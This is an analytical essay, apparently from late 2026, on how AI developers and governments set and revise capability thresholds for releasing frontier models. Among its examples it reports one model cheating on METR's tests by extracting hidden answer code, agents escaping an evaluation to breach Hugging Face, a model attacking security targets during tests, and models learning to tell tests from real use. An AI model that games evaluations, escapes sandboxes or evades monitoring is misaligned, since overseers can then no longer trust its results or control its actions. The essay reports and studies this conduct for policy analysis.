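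On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Constantin attributed the decision to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating, so the rewrite seems to have been a response to those events rather than the result of a scheduled review. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, but it explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU and leaves the older framework in place for the most serious risks.

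The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A competitor's decision can therefore lower the standard for release without any new evidence about the danger.

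Anthropic revises its thresholds often. In 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and amended it three times by the end of May. One amendment clarified that doubling the pace of AI progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Another changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind.

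Anthropic revises its thresholds so often that it has little trouble with stalls. But a company that can change a threshold within weeks could also raise one that a model is about to cross. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. An outside review of the thresholds would help rule it out, but the trust's new power covers only the Risk Reports.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The scientific panel can advise on classifying models, but the act sets no specific date for the panel or the Commission to re-examine the figure. De Mooy still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in August 2026.

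California law imposes the clearest duty to review a threshold. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law therefore requires these companies to reconsider their own thresholds but does not specify what the thresholds should be.

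California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The draft law that the California State Assembly (2025) analysed in July 2025 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the definitions change only if legislators pass a new law.

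The law's reach would grow even if its definitions stayed the same, because developers use more computing power every year. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The law could therefore cover many times more models without anyone deciding that it should. It could also miss dangerous models, because developers can add abilities after the main training with relatively little extra computing power. De Mooy, like Koessler and colleagues, would therefore use a computing-power threshold only as a first filter.

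The department's annual task does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. California defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The arrangements in force in December 2026 were:

| | Threshold | Adviser | Decision-maker | If the adviser reaches no view | What becomes public |
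|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical capabilities in three fields | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Company leadership, under a board committee | The group can ask for more evidence | Test results and reasons for major releases, possibly redacted |
| Anthropic | Capabilities such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Company staff, plus outside reviewers if the trust asks | Company leadership | In February 2026, it published extra risk analysis | Risk Reports, safety goals and policy changes |
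| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Company staff and some outside testers | Internal governance bodies | No release until the safety case satisfies them | Model cards and safety reports |
| European Union | 10²⁵ training operations | Scientific panel | European Commission | The figure applies | A list of models with systemic risk |
| United States | Classified capability test | NSA-led group | NSA director on which models to review; developer on release | Undefined | Nothing required |
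| California | 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Department of Technology, on the definitions only | State legislature | The definitions stay the same | Developers' frameworks and reports on new models |

Only California's arrangement, among those in the table, requires a body outside the companies to review a threshold on a fixed schedule. But that threshold only determines which developers must publish and report information. The companies set the capability thresholds that can hold up a release, and no outside body is required to check regularly whether those are set at the right level.

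### California's plan for state standards

California may soon take over part of that job. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report he had ordered two months earlier. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom also offered it as a template for federal rules, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan" (2026).

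The agency recommends that the state set minimum safety standards for AI companies, to replace the ones they now write for themselves. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), independent evaluators would check models during training, development and deployment. That summary gives no level of capability or risk at which a developer would have to hold back a model, and somebody would still have to find the evidence for a particular level.

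Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would also shift the burden of proof to companies, and that a court could forbid a company to develop its models further until it proved that it complied. Wiblin, a podcast host, supports the plan and wants it to go further. But companies would have to prove compliance only after the state had set a standard, and a regulator unsure where to set one could still hesitate.

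Two other recommendations would give the state its own thresholds, stated in words rather than numbers. Officials could order a company to shut down a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. They would then investigate each emergency and update the state's safety guidance.

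The state could also limit the share of computing power that a company devotes to having AI do AI research, if it judged the risk unacceptable. The risk is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, so officials would at least have regular data to base a limit on.

Evaluators who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to annoy them. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that tests models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. A report described in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* suggests that the state might assign evaluators itself. It also recommends licensing evaluators and revoking the licences of those who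 lose their independence or technical skill.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent evaluators. Before he signed it, the California State Assembly said that under the bill a commission would write minimum and advanced standards for these evaluators. If the final law keeps this arrangement, the commission will be one of the few bodies outside the AI companies whose job is to set standards rather than apply them.

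The November recommendations are not law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the limit on AI research when he welcomed the report. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to make it urgent or the governor calls a special session.

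### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that AI companies instead fund a standards body. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new body would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Independent technical experts would make up most of its board, alongside representatives of industry, the government and open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and modify.

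Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had been "shown to be effective and robust", models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would then decide both what counts as a pass and whether each model had passed. But the quoted wording leaves open how much proof is needed and who would judge the tests, so the voluntary stage could last a long time. The Dutch agreements on medical devices avoided this problem by fixing the required result before anyone collected the data.

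The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI welcomed the idea within a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that somebody should check models before release, but he had argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA with the legal power to block unsafe ones. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, also had doubts about voluntary review. He said that international standards bodies in banking worked because countries and banks faced consequences for ignoring them, and that without consequences, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's plan would meet this objection only if it reached its second stage, when the tests would become mandatory.

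Requiring tests of Chinese models would be harder. Hassabis wanted the tests to cover every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it came from, but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Some of these developers publish their models openly, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it widely.

Hassabis's proposed body might not protect American developers from sudden government decisions. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, warned after the Fable 5 shutdown that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. Hassabis's proposal would leave that power in place, so the government could still stop a model that had passed every test.

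## What evidence is there for comparing one AI release threshold with another?

A company, state or industry body that wants to change a release threshold should be able to explain why the new level would work better than the old one. There is very little direct evidence on this question. Most research on release thresholds is about whether a particular model has crossed one, or whether a model that crosses it is really dangerous. Neither kind of research shows whether a different threshold would work better.

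### Has the model crossed the threshold?

This question has the most evidence, but the measurements become less precise as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

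GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests its final answer had to pass. The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
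|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method has some merit. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, but stealing it may take real skill, and that skill is what matters for some dangers. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which raised the upper limit to more than five years of full-time work, even though this method seems neutral. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

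METR's measurements were more precise a few models earlier. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is eight times the bottom with the usual method, and almost 900 times if the cheating is left out.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves AI. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable for a model well below the threshold, since even a rough measurement can show that the model is far from it, but such evidence would be little help in judging a model close to the threshold.

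Other problems tend to make models look weaker than they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than its eventual users will. Scores can also change when testers slightly reword their instructions.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had the same difficulty in biology. On February 24, 2026, it wrote that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial it had supported gave unclear results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

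Anthropic had treated this doubt as a reason for caution. Since October 2024 its policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and in May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards without being sure that its models had reached the level that required them. This protected against risks from its own models, but Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act. The mere possibility that a model has crossed a threshold is a weak argument for asking them to spend money.

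The ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy. The others were that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could build some safeguards alone. The think tank RAND, for example, had judged it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one list of what the company will do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry list on its own. For models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the two lists are nearly the same, and Anthropic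 expects to meet both. They differ much more for models that could automate AI research, where the industry list calls for a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plans for these models include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, tougher internal attacks on its own safeguards, and published findings that an outside expert reviews. But it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

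The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models. Under the new version, developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This is more flexible, but Anthropic conceded that developers might have very different ideas of a good argument.

For Anthropic's most capable future models, any duty to delay under the policy depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if all its close rivals have shown that they can contain the risk and it has not. If the rivals are close behind and careless, the policy does not require a delay, though an April amendment clarified that the company may still choose to delay.

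GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to retain promises it would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The old policy's simple answer to uncertainty was to add safeguards or stop. The new one describes the uncertainty more candidly but leaves more to Anthropic's judgement when the stakes are highest.

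Even the wording of a threshold can be hard to settle. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the threshold for automated AI research for the second time in four months. A model now crosses it if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI capabilities start to advance at least twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate reached without it, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from better methods and more computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

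In its July change, Anthropic decided that it would not count as meeting the threshold if AI greatly sped up research while something else slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. Reviewers still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and judge whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused any acceleration. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

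### How Astra became Critical

Evidence about hacking can be much clearer, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

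On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached this level. The company based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and set up monitors to watch for risky actions whenever the model used tools. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary". By then the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

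On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical and described what the tests had found:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known software flaws. Those flaws were already public, so the model might have seen the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
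- Experts then set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

The expert assessments are the most convincing of these, because the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found. Breaking a browser and an operating system is impressive, but the threshold covers many critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the results met the threshold, and it chose the more cautious answer.

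Tests of this kind are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A working attack proves Astra can carry it out, but a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools. OpenAI could therefore move from "cannot rule out" to a firm yes in 25 days, but it would have struggled to reach an equally firm no.

The classification did not keep Astra from the public for long. In the same post, OpenAI said its new safeguards were good enough to meet its framework's requirement for release.

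### Is a model above the threshold really dangerous?

A model may pass every biology test and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. The best way to find out whether it helps is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial but did not control its design.

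The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence but used a harmless virus. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

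Only four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% at growing cells, though chance could explain that difference. More of its members also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut that chance by about a quarter,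 or it might have more than doubled it.

The upper end of that interval is probably the trial's most useful result, since it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on a typical task very unlikely. But it applies only to the models and users in the trial. When the trial began, the newest models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available with only about two weeks left. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, a fault that may be largely fixed in later models. The users were also still learning. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

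The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. So the trial could overstate what novices can achieve and understate how much a newer model would help them.

A larger trial would give a more precise answer, but it would arrive late. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 630 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial ended in August 2025 and their paper came out six months later. By late 2026, people deciding on a release were considering models more than a year newer than those the participants had used. British doctors may face the same problem with prostate tests, although AI models change much faster.

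Novices are also only part of the concern. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team. A trial with students provides almost no evidence about this, and nobody could ethically test it directly with experts and real weapons.

Evidence of harm is more direct for cyberattacks, because criminals have already used AI in real ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month, demanding up to $500,000. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Both happened well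 before Astra, so models far below its level can contribute to serious crime. But nobody knows how much of that crime would have happened without AI, or how much worse it gets as models approach Astra's level.

Calling a model dangerous also requires a point of comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, every release may look acceptable, but the danger would grow 2.6-fold over ten releases. OpenAI's biology threshold partly avoids this by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

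### Would a different threshold do better?

The obvious evidence for or against a threshold is what happened after companies released models under it. Unfortunately, a clean record says very little when the feared event is rare. Suppose that companies have released 20 models without a catastrophe, and call the risk of a catastrophe at each release *p*. The chance of 20 safe releases in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest risk that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

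(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty safe releases cannot rule out a risk of 14% per release, which almost everyone would consider intolerable. The highest risk that a run of safe releases cannot rule out is roughly three divided by the number of releases, so bringing it down to 1% would take about 300. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. Showing that AI models met that figure per release would take about 30,000 safe releases.

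Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the releases are comparable. Each generation of models is more capable than the last, and the safeguards change. A person who gets help from a model may also need years to carry out an attack, so a release that looks safe today may turn out to have been unsafe.

Comparing two thresholds takes far more data than estimating the risk under one. If companies released 20 models under each without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per release would be 14% for both, so the comparison would not show which threshold was safer. To have a good chance of telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk, researchers would need about 2,300 releases under each threshold.

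Companies use different thresholds, which might seem to offer a natural experiment like the one in the Australian states. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Amazon asked whether a model would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, included in its threshold a tenfold fall in the cost of finding such flaws. xAI had no cyber threshold yet and relied on its models to refuse harmful requests.

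But Australian blood donors generally gave blood in the state where they lived, whereas attackers can use whichever company's model is easiest to misuse. If one company tightens its threshold, some attackers will switch to another company's model, and total harm may hardly change. If a company loosens its threshold, the victims will include people who have never used its products. Comparing harm company by company would therefore miss much of the effect of either change.

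The burdens of a strict threshold are easier to measure than its benefits. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored, and it knows how long it paused its training runs. A reviewer may therefore have good figures for the delay and computing power a stricter threshold requires but almost none for the harm it prevents, which could make the threshold look worse than it is.

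Companies have changed thresholds anyway, mainly based on arguments. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic decided that if a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help, this would prompt further tests and faster preparation instead of triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic said that it had chosen the original trigger to have something in place while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer thought these abilities required the stricter safeguards. It may have been right, but it had no data comparing outcomes under the two rules.

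### Near misses and staged access

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, reviewers could count near misses instead. OpenAI based a test on one near miss, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that OpenAI's agents had escaped from, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did.

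This is useful evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation, but here too, tests can miss rare behavior. For example, if Astra made no attempts in 50 tests, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect security restrictions more reliably, so the model may do better in situations that resemble the last incident than in a new one.

A fall in near misses can be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they could have learned to avoid detection. By contrast, an airline that reports fewer near collisions has probably become safer, because aircraft cannot learn to avoid detection.

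Reporting is another weakness. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies report AI incidents voluntarily, to databases that do not work together. Companies also publish little about how people use their models, and without usage figures nobody can calculate an incident rate. Five incidents would be alarming in a thousand uses but might not be in a billion.

Staged access can supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and later to extend access to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company can then see how people use the model and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

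But the evidence from early users mostly concerns the safeguards. It can show how often the safeguards stop legitimate work, which OpenAI expected to happen more than it would like. Because OpenAI chooses users who are unlikely to be criminals, the evidence can't show what criminals would do with the same access. Early users are a little like the airline pilots under 60, for whom the FAA had plenty of accident records.

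### Expert estimates and risk models

When there are no outcomes to count, reviewers can ask experts to estimate the risk. The Hong trial gave a rare chance to check such estimates. Before the results were known, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 27% of the AI group (about 21 people) and 12% of the internet group (about 9 people) would complete the core sequence. In fact, 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group completed it.

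The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices could do. They may have been right about the relative effect of AI, because the trial was too small to rule out the doubling they expected. The result is still a reason not to base a threshold on expert opinion alone. Experts' estimates could just as easily be too low on another question, and nobody can check their estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened.

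Risk models use estimates more carefully by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating each one separately. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities such as an attacker's skill, the help a model gives and the strength of the victim's defences. The network records how the probability of each quantity depends on the others, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the rest.

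A very small example with invented numbers shows how such a model could compare two thresholds. Suppose that 1,000 attackers a year try to use a certain AI model. The current threshold does not cover the model, so it has only ordinary safeguards, which stop 60% of them from getting help. A lower threshold would cover it and require stronger safeguards that stop 90%. An attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. The number of successful attacks is then:

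current threshold: 400 × 6% + 600 × 2% = 36

lower threshold: 100 × 6% + 900 × 2% = 24

The lower threshold prevents 12 attacks a year. But the 6% is a guess, and the real figure might be only 3%. Stronger safeguards might also get in the way of people who use the model to repair software. If that left systems less secure, and every attack became one percentage point more likely to succeed, the comparison would change again:

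| Success rate with AI help | Do stronger safeguards slow the defenders? | Attacks under current threshold | Attacks under lower threshold | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | 36 | 24 | 12 fewer |
| 3% | No | 24 | 21 | 3 fewer |
| 6% | Yes | 36 | 34 | 2 fewer |
| 3% | Yes | 24 | 31 | 7 more |

By the definition used for the lakeside town, this evidence is immature, because either threshold could be the better one. The model shows where the uncertainty comes from and how far a given piece of evidence should change reviewers' estimates, though it does not remove the uncertainty. If reviewers think that 3% and 6% are equally likely, and five out of 100 test attacks with AI help succeed, the probability of the higher figure rises only from 50% to about 62%. They would need a much bigger test to be confident.

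Jackson and colleagues tried their method on phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Phishing is a sensible first case because it is common and there is plenty of data on it. The method will be much harder to use for an AI-assisted pandemic, where most of the probabilities would have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues do not claim to have found the right threshold, and they acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations.

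Ziosi and colleagues think risk modelling for frontier AI is at an early stage. Researchers have modelled several kinds of cyberattack, but they have no settled way to combine test scores, incident reports and trials like Hong's into one estimate. Readers may also overlook how little evidence supports a precise-looking number. A committee that saw only the top row of the table might lower the threshold with far too much confidence.

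Reviewers could look for a threshold that does tolerably well across many possible futures instead of the one that looks best on average. Planners already use this approach, called robust decision making, for climate and disaster risks, though it is largely untested for frontier AI. In the invented example, the lower threshold does better in three cases out of four, but a reviewer who thought the fourth likely would have good reason to hesitate before choosing it. Evidence on whether stronger safeguards slow the defenders would help as much as another test of the model's capabilities, and OpenAI could start collecting it from early users.

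## Could reviews of AI release thresholds stall too?

Reviews of AI thresholds could stall because the reviewers have even less comparative evidence than the blood advisers had in 2010. So far, though, companies have more often changed their thresholds without such evidence than stalled.

### Why a review might stall

Much of the best evidence about harm appears only after a company releases a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

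Reviewers are therefore more likely to get evidence that a threshold is too lax than that it is too strict. If a company releases a model and criminals misuse it, reviewers learn something about whether the threshold was too lax, but nobody learns whether a model that was held back would have been safe to release. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That may well have been the right decision, but it will produce no data on what the public would have done with the model, just as the FAA's age limit produced no data on how airline pilots would have performed at 61.

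AI companies have one advantage over the FAA because they don't all follow the same rule. If one company holds a model back, a rival may release a similar one within months. The rival's experience would be only a rough guide, as Australia's was for the FDA, since its safeguards and customers may be different. Some evidence also comes from accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, though Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

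Advisers may also ask for proof that nobody is producing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that much of the best information about how far AI has automated AI research stays inside the companies, and that disclosure laws do not cover most of it. Companies may not want to have this information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later count against the company in court. An outside committee could therefore spend years asking for data that only a company can collect.

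This argument is strong but incomplete, since companies have paid for some inconvenient research, including part of the biology trial. Congress may also require more disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the government confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

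New data would not settle every dispute, however. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing AI risk into three types: experts lack a technical consensus, AI companies' habits conflict with established ways of managing risk, or everyone agrees on what companies should do but they do it badly. Research helps mainly with the first type. If reviewers disagree about how much risk is acceptable but blame a lack of data, they can wait indefinitely.

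### Why it might not

The best reason to doubt that AI reviews will stall is that several companies already take precautions without waiting for proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI treated Astra similarly when it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities.

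But a "cannot rule out" rule only helps to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, not where the threshold should be. It may also be hard to reverse. To remove the extra safeguards, a company would need a strong argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic said in February that it could no longer make one for biology. The rule makes it less likely that a company will skip precautions because the danger is unproven. The safeguards may be fully justified, but the rule would keep them in place even if they were not.

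Companies also revise their policies far more often than the FDA or the FAA did. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first lasted 13 months, but the four before the July version each lasted less than seven weeks. By comparison, the American panel on skin cancer screening completed four reviews in 22 years.

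Governments can't revise thresholds that fast. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing-power thresholds in European and American policy. The EU was still using its threshold almost two years later. As more governments write thresholds into law, their reviews may look more like the FDA's than Anthropic's.

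Evidence about AI also arrives much sooner than evidence about blood donors did. In March 2025, a group advising California's governor published a draft report on AI policy. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), reported in June that the evidence linking AI models to the risk of chemical and biological weapons had grown since the draft. In February, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

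Nearly all of this evidence is about what models can do, not about where a threshold should be, and it soon goes out of date. Rapid progress could even prolong a stall, because reviewers can always find a reason to wait a few more months for results on the next model.

Finally, incidents can force a change that no committee has agreed on. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework followed the breach of Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

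Incidents mostly lead to stricter rules, though, because they can show that a threshold is too lax but not that a company held back a harmless model. People can also learn from a first incident only if it is small enough to recover from. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped engineers discount the warnings before the tenth, which killed the crew.

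### What the record shows

A review of AI release thresholds can fail by stalling or by changing a threshold without evidence that the new one is better. A stalled review might keep a lax threshold because nobody can prove that it is dangerous, or a strict one because nobody can prove that a looser one is safe. The record from 2025 and 2026 shows some signs of lax rules surviving for lack of proof, no clear case of a strict rule surviving for that reason, and many changes made without evidence comparing the old and new rules.

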